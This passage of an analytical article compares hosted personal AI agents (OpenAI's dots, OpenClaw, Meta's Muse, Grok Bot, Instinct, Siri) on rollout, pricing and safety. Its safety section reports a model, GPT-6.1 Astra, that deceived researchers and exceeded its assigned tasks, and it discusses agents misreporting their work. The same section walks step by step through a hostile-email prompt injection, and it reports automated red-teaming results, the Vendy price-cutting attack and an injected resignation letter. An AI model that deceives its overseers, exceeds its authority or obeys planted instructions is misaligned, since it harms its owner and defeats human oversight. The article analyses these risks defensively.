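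Unlike an OpenClaw user, a dot's user doesn't choose the model. Thibault Sottiaux, the OpenAI executive in charge of ChatGPT, thinks this is an advantage. He complained in an interview that people now practically needed a doctorate in choosing models, and said he wanted to get rid of the model menus as soon as possible (reported by 董 in *“重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”*). He has a point about ordinary users, though Steinberger's Austrian friend needed the choice when Anthropic blocked his subscription.

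### Delegation, memory and work nobody asked for

A dot can delegate work. In *Vibe Check*, Dan Shipper (2026), who runs the technology publication Every, describes giving his dot, Boo, a job and having it start and manage other ChatGPT threads to do it. Boo also sorted his incoming email and Slack messages so that he could deal with them without opening his inbox. OpenClaw agents can start other agents too. By mid-October, OpenAI had brought this arrangement to ordinary chat, where its GPT-6 Pro model could have several agents work on parts of the same task.

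Each person has one dot for now, although 董 reports that Sottiaux already had one that only watched Twitter for him. OpenClaw users can already run more than one agent.

OpenAI says that a dot uses feedback to learn things such as how its user thinks and what standard of work they expect. The launch post describes how this works in much less detail than OpenClaw's documentation does. An OpenClaw user who wants to know why the agent keeps booking aisle seats can open its memory file, MEMORY.md, in a text editor, though this mainly helps people who would think to do so.

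Shipper's best example of a dot acting on its own initiative came when he was rescheduling a flight. Boo pointed out that the new time clashed with a meeting request in Slack that he hadn't read yet. No single app could have caught the clash, because the flight and the request were in different places.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A dot might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-matching policy and, with approval, request a refund. It might also see that the internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. A dot presumably relies on timers and events to start these tasks, as OpenClaw does. On the day dots came out, OpenAI also let changes in a connected app start an automation in ChatGPT.

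### Calls, texts and whose account it is

People can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, or by calling it. According to oaoage, they can also call it through Apple CarPlay. Since 28 October, some Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to text their dots over iMessage or RCS, the standard that has largely replaced SMS on Android phones. OpenAI's launch post doesn't list WhatsApp, where OpenClaw began, among the channels.

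OpenClaw links to a user's account and can send messages from it. A dot, by contrast, can exchange texts only with its owner and has no access to the owner's other conversations. It therefore can't answer an iMessage from the owner's brother about their father's iPad, the errand Hannes Rudolph imagined for OpenClaw 2.0, or send hundreds of unwanted iMessages, as one OpenClaw user's agent did in February.

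OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses. Ortiz reports that users will be able to forward an email to their dot and ask for help with it. This could suit people who don't want to connect a whole mailbox, though the dot would miss anything they didn't forward, such as a price rise in an internet bill.

### Who can have one, and at what price

At first, people with personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro to use dots. Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, depending on how much the subscriber wants to use it, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. In November, OpenAI tested dots with some subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI released them more widely on 2 December.

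| Date in 2026 | Who could use dots |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland; Business Premium customers in supported markets; Enterprise customers whose administrators switched on a beta |
| 18 November | Enterprise customers by default, unless their administrators opted out |
| 2 December | Plus subscribers worldwide, and Pro subscribers in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland |

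Personal plans include dots only for people aged 18 or over. The Enterprise row follows OpenAI's help page. Ortiz writes instead that dots will switch on by default for Enterprise customers when a free period ends on 13 January. But OpenAI's 2 December announcement also describes them as already on by default, so January is probably just when OpenAI starts charging.

Ortiz attributes the nine-week European delay to regulatory approvals. The delay was short compared with the seven and a half months OpenAI took to launch dots anywhere, but people in Austria still couldn't get a dot on a personal plan until this week.

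Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI had started with Pro because dots need a lot of computing and a small release would show how people used them. Figures from OpenClaw support the first reason. Half-hourly checks can use 480,000 tokens a day, or 14.4 million a month. At the average price in Steinberger's May bill, about $2.16 per million tokens, the checks alone would cost about $31 a month, before the agent did any tasks. Plus has long cost $20 a month in the United States. OpenAI can run its models for less than it charges others, and dots may not check so often, but a careless design could easily cost more than the subscription brings in.

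OpenAI was also short of computing power before dots arrived. In August it brought back a limit on how much Plus subscribers could use ChatGPT Work and Codex in any five hours. Android Authority reported that Sottiaux gave managing computing resources as a reason.

So far OpenAI has hidden much of the cost from users. It didn't count dots towards anyone's allowance for the first month. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the company kept the extended limits in place at the end of October. The limits were still temporarily higher than normal when Plus subscribers joined in December.

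Jobs that a dot hands to Codex or ChatGPT Work are the exception, and count against the plan at the usual rate, according to oaoage. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that a single allowance, measured in tokens, will cover both ChatGPT and Codex from December. OpenAI expects that most people won't run out more often than they do now. But a dot may decide to start three threads without the user knowing. Shipper's way of using Boo, with the dot managing threads all day, could use up a small plan quickly.

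OpenClaw, by contrast, is free and has no usage cap, so the only limit may be the bill from the model's provider. A household that dislikes surprise bills would probably prefer an agent that hits a usage cap and stops before the week ends to one that runs up $300 in that week.

### What reviewers found

Shipper tested dots for a few days before the launch and couldn't recommend them. Boo dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often failed to connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. He and Boo both got confused about where it should be working, since it could use its own computer, the browser in his main thread or a separate thread it was managing. People running OpenClaw usually know which computer the agent is on.

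Even so, the dot became his main way of using ChatGPT, and he often used it where he would once have started a new Codex thread. I give this more weight than I would give praise, because people don't usually make a habit of using software that annoys them unless it is useful. He advised most readers to wait a week or two for fixes.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was more enthusiastic. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of his article, reports that dots impressed him more than the other agents he had tried, although his testing was limited. His dot, Kicker, turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy. For an insurance broker's form, it found the lease, looked through city websites and checked budget documents.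 That errand is a good test of a personal agent because the answers were in several places and most people would put off such dull work.

Ortiz had long doubted that agents were much use, but by December she had changed her mind. One day she clicked on the dots tab, and setting up a dot took little more than that. The dot then began sending her observations that "honestly amazed" her. She doesn't describe any of them in the article, so her account is better evidence that dots are easy to start using than that they do difficult things well.

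All three reviewers are journalists with crowded inboxes, and none of them counted how many tasks their dots finished or got wrong. There are also no public figures for how many people have a dot, or how many still use one after a month. Sottiaux's figure of about 1.2 billion users, which 董 reports, is for ChatGPT as a whole. Dots are currently for paying users, but Sottiaux plans to build everything dots can do into ChatGPT, and Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a version for "billions of people someday".

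### How much of this is Steinberger's work

Dots look a lot like OpenClaw, and Shipper told his readers to think of OpenClaw when he explained them. But OpenAI had its own versions of most of the parts before it hired Steinberger:

| What a dot does | What OpenAI had before February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Uses its own computer | ChatGPT agent, from July 2025 |
| Starts work unprompted | Pulse, from September 2025 |
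| Remembers preferences | ChatGPT's memory, from 2024 |
| Takes calls and messages | A phone number and a WhatsApp account for ChatGPT, from December 2024 |
| Hands work to other threads | Codex, which could run several coding tasks at once from May 2025, though the user assigned them |
| Keeps everything in one lasting conversation | Nothing very close |

OpenClaw's influence is most plausible in the last row and in the decision to combine the parts. Steinberger had shown that people would put up with a difficult installation to get one assistant that remembered them, acted for them and answered their messages. OpenAI could have learned this without hiring him, because OpenClaw's code and the excitement about it were public. If the unreleased work OpenAI showed him during recruitment included an early personal agent, the project was under way before he joined.

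Ahmed and Sottiaux are the people publicly associated with dots. Ortiz names Ahmed as the leader of the work and doesn't mention Steinberger. Android Authority called Sottiaux the head of Codex and ChatGPT in August, and 董 adds dots to his responsibilities. Fidji Simo, who discussed personal agents with Heath while a senior OpenAI executive, has since left the company. Her departure might have made room for Steinberger to take charge of personal agents, but Sottiaux explained the plans for dots after the launch. The February headlines about Steinberger leading OpenAI's personal agents therefore look wrong, at least for this product.

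Steinberger may still have contributed a good deal to dots. Claw Labs, the team he leads inside OpenAI, works on "shared product improvements", which could include dots. He is also one of the heaviest users of Codex anywhere, and dots hand work to Codex, so problems he found while running 100 copies of it at once could have led to fixes that benefit every dot. But this is a guess, since no public account identifies a feature of dots that he or Claw Labs designed, and his visible work since the hire has mostly been on OpenClaw.

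Similar products from other companies make the resemblance to OpenClaw even weaker evidence. Shipper thought dots looked more like Meta's Muse and Grok Bots than like OpenClaw. Meta, which had failed to hire Steinberger, was promoting Muse heavily the week before dots came out.

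## Whether hosted agents are safe enough for ordinary users

In February, Steinberger said he would make OpenClaw easy to install only once it was secure enough to recommend to his mother. Dots have mostly solved the installation problem, but it is harder to say whether they are safe for someone who never opens the settings. To check its owner in for a flight, a dot needs the same combination of access to private mail, messages from strangers and outside connections that critics objected to in OpenClaw.

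An outsider can mislead a personal agent, usually through prompt injection. The agent can also do more than its user asked, or misreport what it did, without any outsider involved. Protection against one danger may not help against the other. A model that ignored every hostile email could still falsely report that it had checked in for a flight.

### What a dot's owner controls

A dot works in the apps its owner chooses to connect, and the owner decides what it may do without asking. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, covers permissions, approvals and built-in safeguards. A companion post, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), adds that each dot has a protected workspace on its own computer. Owners can write Custom Rules for their dots, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

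Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). These include payments and website logins, but it is less clear whether forwarding an email or declining an invitation counts. Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio interview for him. Declining an invitation by mistake could lose a freelancer work, even though the dot spent no money.

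The biggest improvement on OpenClaw is that these protections come with the product. OpenClaw's owner has to switch on a sandbox to keep the agent away from personal files. A dot starts out on a separate computer, so a bad command would probably damage that computer rather than the files on the owner's laptop. But many of a personal agent's most dangerous permissions involve its owner's accounts. Isolating the computer does little to stop a dot from misusing a mailbox that its owner has connected.

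OpenAI has also relaxed one of its stricter limits. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work used to stop when a website required a password. It now works on websites where the user signs in, according to OpenAI's help pages, and dots gained a similar ability this month. OpenAI could hardly avoid this change if it wanted useful agents, because many airlines require a login. But a hostile web page may now reach an agent that is logged in to a valuable account.

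### Data, and taking access back

A dot runs on a computer in the cloud, so its owner has to trust OpenAI with whatever the dot reads. OpenClaw usually sends text to a model provider too, but its memory files stay on the user's own computer. A mailbox also contains messages from other people, who haven't agreed to let a dot read them.

Owners can withdraw access by disconnecting an app in ChatGPT. With Google and many other services, they can also revoke access in the other company's settings, which is useful if someone has broken into their ChatGPT account. Neither step can recall an email that has already been sent. Information the dot got from the mailbox may also remain in its conversation or in ChatGPT's memory, so the owner may have to delete it there.

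OpenAI has a help page that explains what a dot can access, how it uses and protects information, and when it needs approval, but an ordinary user would have to know to look for it. Companies get finer controls. For example, an administrator can stop ChatGPT from reading Outlook emails with certain sensitivity labels. Households don't label their email, so this kind of control wouldn't help them. They could connect a calendar but not their email, but then the dot couldn't find a flight booking in their inbox.

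### A hostile email, step by step

Suppose the traveller has connected a mailbox and asks a dot to check in for tomorrow's flight. The dot searches the mailbox and finds an email that seems to come from the airline. It says assistants must forward the booking to a certain address to complete check-in, but that address belongs to a thief.

| Point in the attack | What could stop it | Who or what has to judge |
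|---|---|---|
| The dot finds the email | The owner never connected the mailbox | The owner, perhaps weeks earlier |
| The dot reads the instruction | Training against prompt injection | The dot's model |
| The dot prepares to forward the booking | A Custom Rule, such as asking before writing to anyone new | The owner writes the rule, but software or a model has to apply it |
| The dot is about to send it | The separate check | Presumably another model |
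| The dot asks for approval | The traveller refuses | The traveller, relying on the dot's description |

How well Custom Rules protect users depends on how they are enforced. If ordinary software blocks mail to new recipients, even a completely misled dot can't send the booking. If the rule is only text that a model interprets, it could fail much as Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent did. OpenAI describes the rules as a way to "set your preferences", which suggests that a model interprets them, but that wording is weak evidence.

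The separate check could be more reliable if it compares the traveller's request with the proposed action and never reads the hostile email. A request to "check me in" doesn't call for sending the booking to a stranger. But the traveller might well want a dot to send it to a colleague or a hotel, so a check that blocked every unexpected action would make the dot much less useful.

An agent can leak a booking code without sending anything that looks like a message, just by opening a web address that contains the code. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The flaw let an attacker extract data without any action by the user, so even a careful user had no approval request to refuse.

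OpenAI encountered the email problem with an earlier agent in its Atlas browser, which it has since retired. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. A dot does considerably more than Atlas did, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user.

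### How often attacks work on newer models

The 1 per cent success rate that OpenClaw cites came from members of the public attacking a model from 2025. Both models and attackers have improved a lot since then.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls specific content, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It earns a reward when it makes the target fail, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the targets improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

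OpenAI first tried GPT-Red on GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a 2025 study in which people attacked models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table also includes the October results for GPT-6 Sol that Cross reports, converted from success rates to failure rates.

| Model under attack | Attack | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | People, using indirect injection | 13% of scenarios |
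| GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red, in the same scenarios | 84% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's direct injection test | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |

The last row is closest to the traveller's email, because the model comes across the instruction in something it reads. The GPT-5.1 figures count scenarios in which an attack succeeded, so they aren't comparable with the rates below them. But they show that a test with human attackers can greatly understate what an automated attacker could do.

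OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to obtain the 0.05 per cent figure, so a differently trained attacker might do much better. The training clearly worked against GPT-Red, which had succeeded against nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI also measured success in held-out environments and checked that the model hadn't become safer merely by refusing legitimate requests.

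Progress on indirect injection looks slower. In July, OpenAI said its latest model scored above 97 per cent on several indirect tests and called them saturated, meaning too easy to be informative. In October, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent. The tests may have become harder in between, in which case the similar scores would understate the progress.

A failure rate of 2.87 per cent is high for a mass-market product. If an attacker sent one equally effective email to 10,000 agents, about 287 would follow its instructions. If a separate check then stopped four in five of those attacks, about 57 would still succeed, or more if the email also fooled the check. Most hostile emails are probably weaker than the attacks in OpenAI's test, so the failure rate for an ordinary inbox is probably lower. Dots also launched on GPT-6 Astra, which may do better or worse than Sol.

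Attackers can also practise on a copy of an agent before they attack the real one. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attack on a simulated Vendy, then used it on the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said new safeguards were being tested.

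An attacker could subscribe to ChatGPT Plus and practise on their own dot. Everyone's dot has much the same model and protections, so an attack that worked on one would have a fair chance of working on many others. OpenClaw installations vary more, which makes them harder to attack all at once. But OpenAI can repair every dot as soon as it has a fix, while a vulnerable OpenClaw installation stays vulnerable until its owner updates it. For people who rarely install updates, a hosted agent is probably safer overall.

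OpenAI also offers stronger protection, called Lockdown Mode, to people who expect attacks. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*, describes it as meant for the small set of users who might need it. It suits a journalist or an executive whom someone is deliberately targeting, but does little for an ordinary user who has never heard of it and receives the same hostile email as 10,000 other people.

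### When the agent misleads its own user

On 28 September, the day before dots launched, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately.

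Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on both counts (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra launch after researchers flag safety risks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the launch as delayed rather than cancelled, and quotes OpenAI as saying that this version "didn't meet the bar". OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

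This reflects well on OpenAI's testing. The company gave up a release it had planned for the following month, in a week when it badly wanted attention for its new agents. But Gangwar also writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which is what a personal agent needs. A more capable model can therefore be less trustworthy than the one it replaces, and dot owners don't choose their model, so they have to rely on OpenAI to catch the problem each time. Being "worse than its predecessor" also doesn't mean that the predecessor, which every dot ran on at launch, was always honest.

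A personal agent might misreport its work by claiming to have compared five internet providers after looking at one. Someone choosing between a dot, a Grok Bot and Meta's Muse would need to know how often the model behind each one misreports, how often hostile emails fool it, and which actions need approval.

OpenAI has also said that its AI agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to a caption in a Hindustan Times report. Those agents weren't dots, which came out after the report. Still, a user's own settings are only part of the protection, since OpenAI's other agents may handle the same data.

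### Approving without reading

Approval is the last protection against both dangers, and it depends on a person who may be busy or bored. If a dot asks for approval ten times a day and nearly all the requests are harmless, its owner gets used to approving them and gradually stops reading them.

Fewer requests might therefore protect people better. Suppose an owner who gets ten a day reads one in ten, and an owner who gets one a day reads four in five. If each owner refuses any harmful request they read, the first would stop 10 per cent of harmful actions. The second would stop 80 per cent of those the dot asked about. If the dot failed to ask about a share *m* of harmful actions, the second owner would stop:

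0.8 × (1 − *m*)

This is better than 10 per cent as long as *m* is below 87.5 per cent. The reading rates are invented, but the result suggests that a dot can miss quite a few dangerous actions and still do better than one that asks about everything. OpenAI seems to be taking this approach of asking selectively, with approval for sensitive actions, Custom Rules for personal preferences and a separate check before the dot acts. Its success depends on how well a model can identify sensitive actions.

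A misleading approval request can fool even an owner who reads it carefully. A dot that believed the hostile email might ask, "Send the booking to the airline's check-in desk?" when the address is actually the thief's. A dishonest model could do the same without any such email. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor reporting was so serious because people can't supervise an agent by relying on its false account of what it is doing. An approval screen would be more useful if ordinary software filled in the actual recipient and attachments, so that the owner didn't have to trust the model's summary.

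Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* encourages owners to set limits before they start. Some owners will enjoy doing this, but most of the people Steinberger had in mind won't, so their safety depends on a dot's default settings.

On present evidence, dots are safer for ordinary users than OpenClaw is, but a dot with access to a whole mailbox, saved logins and a payment card still needs an owner who reads its requests. Steinberger could reasonably recommend a more limited dot to his mother, such as one that can see her calendar and draft messages for her to send, but has no payment card. He would probably have to set those limits for her, as he set up OpenClaw for his Austrian friend.

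## How Meta, Apple, SpaceXAI and others compete for the same users

Meta lost Steinberger to OpenAI but launched a personal agent three weeks before OpenAI did. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk created by merging his AI business xAI into SpaceX, had launched one four weeks before Meta. Hiring Steinberger therefore didn't make OpenAI first, though it could still have helped OpenAI build a better agent or reach more people.

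| Agent | Launch in 2026 | How people use it | Price | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots | 29 September | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams, phone calls and, for some, texts | Part of ChatGPT Plus, Pro and business plans | Unknown |
| Meta's Muse | 8 September | Its own app, a website or WhatsApp | Free, $20 or $100 a month | Over 10 million accounts by 21 October |
| SpaceXAI's Grok Bot | 11 August, as a beta | Mac and iPhone apps | Part of some Grok and Cursor subscriptions | Unknown |
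| Instinct | Summer, by invitation | Text messages and phone calls | Free | Over 100,000 by September |
| Apple's new Siri | Announced in June for the autumn | Built into the iPhone | Comes with an iPhone 15 Pro or newer | Unknown |

### Muse and Meta's messaging apps

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Muse the first personal agent "built for everyone". It was initially available only to adults in the United States, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

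Muse works much like a dot. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. A traveller could ask Muse on WhatsApp to check in for tomorrow's flight, and Muse would open the airline's website on that machine. A separate agent called Sentinel controls what Muse can send to the internet and asks the user about sensitive actions.

Muse could also pay for things from the start. It uses Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, to create single-use card numbers. Dots got their wallet nearly three months later.

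The biggest difference at launch was price. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expected the free version to be enough for "the vast majority of users". Three weeks later, the cheapest personal plan with a dot cost $100 a month.

Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. Muse reached that total in six weeks, and it is over four times the estimated number of deployed OpenClaw agents. But an account is free and takes a minute to open, and the figure doesn't show how many people used Muse for a second task.

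Meta can advertise Muse to the average of 3.64 billion people a day who use Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp. Muse can also draw on what people do in those apps, for example by turning a recipe video they saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Meta's launch post describes messaging Muse in WhatsApp, but not letting it read the user's other chats.

Muse reached Britain on 24 November, amid concern about what data it might be accessing (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*). Meta announced Muse's arrival in the EU on 7 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests that Europeans use Muse to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find handmade Christmas gifts in Berlin. OpenAI had released dots to European subscribers on 2 December, so Meta was eight days earlier in Britain and OpenAI five days earlier in the EU. Outside Europe, OpenAI was available in far more countries,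 because it sold dots in most of the world from the first day, while Meta began with one country.

### Grok Bot and several agents at once

Grok Bot gives each user a team of agents. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) says the designers replaced the usual list of past chats with a list of bots, each with its own responsibility. In its sample screen, one bot has cut the inbox to three emails and another is still missing a taxi receipt from Tuesday. The bots can also start work without a prompt.

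This arrangement is one form that Altman's "extremely multi-agent" future could take, and SpaceXAI sold it first. Each ChatGPT user still has only one dot, although OpenAI has promised more.

The bots share a computer in the cloud and sign in to websites and apps there. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), this lets them use services with no API, the kind of connection programs normally need. A bot could check someone in for a flight without the airline having to prepare anything. SpaceXAI first built Grok Bot for its own staff, and most of its examples are still office tasks in sales, marketing and bug fixing.

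It is hard to say what Grok Bot costs. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* reported that only the most expensive Grok and Cursor plans included it at first. (Cursor is a coding tool that SpaceX bought in the summer.) SpaceXAI's launch post now lists cheaper plans too. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘Rough and Tumble’ in AI*, the company rebundled its X and Grok subscriptions in October at $8 to $200 a month. By November, Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, was warning readers about a "jumble" of plans. The usage limits are simpler than with dots, because work for a bot never counts against the user's ordinary Grok or Cursor allowance.

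SpaceXAI's main advantage is computing power. It has enough to lease some to its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It may eventually have to choose between leasing that capacity and using it for its own bots. In July, SpaceXAI priced its Grok 4.5 model at $2 per million input tokens, against $5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices, the half-hourly checks that can use 480,000 tokens a day would cost about $29 a month with Grok and $72 with Claude. These are prices for outside customers, and both companies have since released newer models, but the difference shows why cheap computing matters so much for an agent that runs constantly.

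### Instinct and Town

Users text or call Instinct, which has no app to install, and it does the job with its own phone line and computer. Its founder, Noah Shinn, is 23 and left university in 2023. 智东西's *14人、估值671亿，造出Meta Muse劲敌* (2026), a Chinese report, puts the staff at 14.

A phone line is useful to an agent because it can make bookings without going through a website. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Instinct can avoid that risk by calling the restaurant.

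Instinct can also access more kinds of personal data than most competitors. 智东西 lists email, messages, calendar, screen, audio and location. An agent with all of these could hear two people agree on dinner and book a table without being asked, but it would have to listen to someone who isn't its user. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler credits Instinct's popularity partly to how much it does unprompted and notes a backlash over security and trust.

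Investors have valued Instinct very generously. Its valuation rose fivefold within weeks to $2.5 billion in August, according to *Un nuovo assistente IA vale già 2,5 miliardi prima del lancio* (Martin, 2026). On 28 September, the day before dots came out, it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, according to *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026). *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the company had passed 100,000 users and disclosed no revenue, and that its founder doesn't want to charge users at all. If it had 100,000 users on the day of the deal, investors valued it at $100,000 per user. It probably had more by then, but even with a million users the valuation would be $10,000 per user.

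This makes Fridman's February suggestion that Steinberger could raise billions for his own company look realistic. But he would also have faced problems like those Instinct had in its first months. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported in September that Instinct was looking for more computing power just as Meta introduced a competing product.

Start-ups that rent their models also risk having the supplier cut them off. Siegler points out that OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor. He also sees a case for staying neutral, because a start-up can switch to whichever model is best or to a cheap Chinese one, as OpenClaw's users can.

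Town, the other start-up Siegler singles out, is less aimed at consumers than Instinct. Investors valued Town at more than $1 billion almost as soon as it appeared.

### Apple, Google and control of the phone

On an iPhone, one app normally can't read another's messages or press its buttons. Dots and Muse get around this by working on computers in the cloud, through websites and online accounts. Apple wrote the restrictions and can make exceptions for Siri. Sacra's investor research piece *Platform Assistants vs Independent Agents* argues that a separate assistant could then seem like one more set of permissions to manage.

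Apple announced the rebuilt Siri on 8 June, two years after it first promised one. According to BGR's *Ditch Siri For These 5 iOS Compatible Alternatives*, it can understand context, search the web and use information from the owner's apps. It might find a flight booking without the owner connecting anything. Checking the owner in would depend partly on the airline, because developers decide which of their app's functions Siri can operate. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) judged that Apple was delivering a good conversational assistant after its rivals had moved on to agents.

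Apple couldn't build the new Siri on its own models and turned to Google's Gemini. The analyst Evans (2026) wrote in January that Gemini would run on Apple's devices and on cloud computers Apple controls, so Google would see no personal data. *You can now make Claude your iPhone's Siri*, a developer's blog post, says instead that the hardest requests go to Google's cloud. The post also says owners can make ChatGPT, Claude or Grok their default AI in Siri. If so, a better Siri could bring OpenAI more users, though anyone who chose ChatGPT there would get OpenAI's model and not a dot.

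Apple's caution may hold Siri back. According to Stratechery's *Digital Assistants*, the protections around Apple's products feel like limitations now that AI can do more. Some competitors would rather not depend on Apple. In *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be the Smartphone*, Webster (2026) reported in May that OpenAI and Amazon were both building phones. On 3 December, Meta began selling a small device for talking to Muse, according to its *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026).

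Google may be in the strongest position. In January it launched Personal Intelligence, which draws on a person's Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches, and by September it was releasing an agent called Gemini Spark in phases. Sacra's *Google Gemini Strategic Threat* reports that Gemini has more than a billion monthly users and can carry out over 40 kinds of action in Android apps. Google already stores Gmail users' email, including flight confirmations, so it doesn't need to persuade them to hand it over. Siegler thinks no company yet has the full combination of model, harness and hardware. Google, which makes Gemini, Android and the Pixel phones, seems close, though Siegler doubts its confidence in itself.

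Anthropic has concentrated on work, and its nearest product is Claude Cowork. According to Anuma, Anthropic expanded Cowork beyond the desktop in July, just before ChatGPT Work launched. Cowork competes more with ChatGPT Work than with dots. Siegler ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders in models for agents, so Anthropic could probably build a consumer agent quickly.

About 1.2 billion people are already in the habit of asking OpenAI's ChatGPT for help. Many have told it a good deal about themselves, and a dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers. The Rundown's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* (2026) argues that Muse has to be convenient enough for people to choose it alongside an assistant they already use. Dots don't have that problem, but OpenAI has so far offered them only to paying customers. Stratechery also found them "pretty confusing", though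 it saw vision in them too.

### A subscription against a share of sales

OpenAI earns money from dots mainly through subscriptions. Meta also sells subscriptions, but Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that it planned to charge businesses a fee as well when Muse helped them complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get Stripe to raise credit limits.

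Suppose the fee is 2 per cent. To bring in as much as a $20 subscription, a user would have to spend this much through Muse each month:

$20 ÷ 0.02 = $1,000

Few people would spend that much. A household that takes two $1,500 trips a year averages $250 a month on travel, which would earn Meta $5. If it also had Muse buy $600 of groceries a month, Meta would earn another $12. Meta would get the full $17 only if every airline, hotel and shop had agreed to pay the fee. Siegler notes that most people book too few trips for it to become a habit, even though travel is the favourite example in demonstrations of agents.

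Meta can make up for this by having many users. If 10 million people each spent $50 a month through Muse, the fee would bring in $10 million a month, the same as 500,000 subscribers paying $20 a month. The fee also lets Meta earn money from people who would never pay for a subscription.

Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Meta's revenue in the third quarter was $64.6 billion, or a little under $6 a month for each of its daily users. If Muse charged a 2 per cent fee and had no subscriptions, its average user would have to spend about $300 a month to match that. The figure would be higher in the United States, Muse's first market, because advertisers pay much more than average to reach Americans.

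The same money also has to cover computing costs. Half-hourly checks cost $31 a month at Steinberger's May rate. If Muse cost Meta that much to run, a 2 per cent fee would cover it only for someone who spent $1,550 a month. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese account of the same call, reports that Zuckerberg plans to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year and expects large profits only in several years. If the cost fell to a tenth, $155 of monthly spending would be enough. Meta can afford to wait because it made a profit of $9.86 billion in the quarter, even after a huge legal settlement, whereas Instinct has to keep raising money.

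Apple can give Siri away because people have to buy a phone to use it. If someone bought an $800 iPhone because of the new Siri, Apple would take in as much as from 40 payments on a $20 monthly subscription. But most buyers would have replaced their phones eventually, so Siri adds less revenue than that.

### How the money could bend the advice

Suppose a user's washing machine breaks. A local repairer would fix it for $100, and a new machine costs $600. The user asks an agent what to do.

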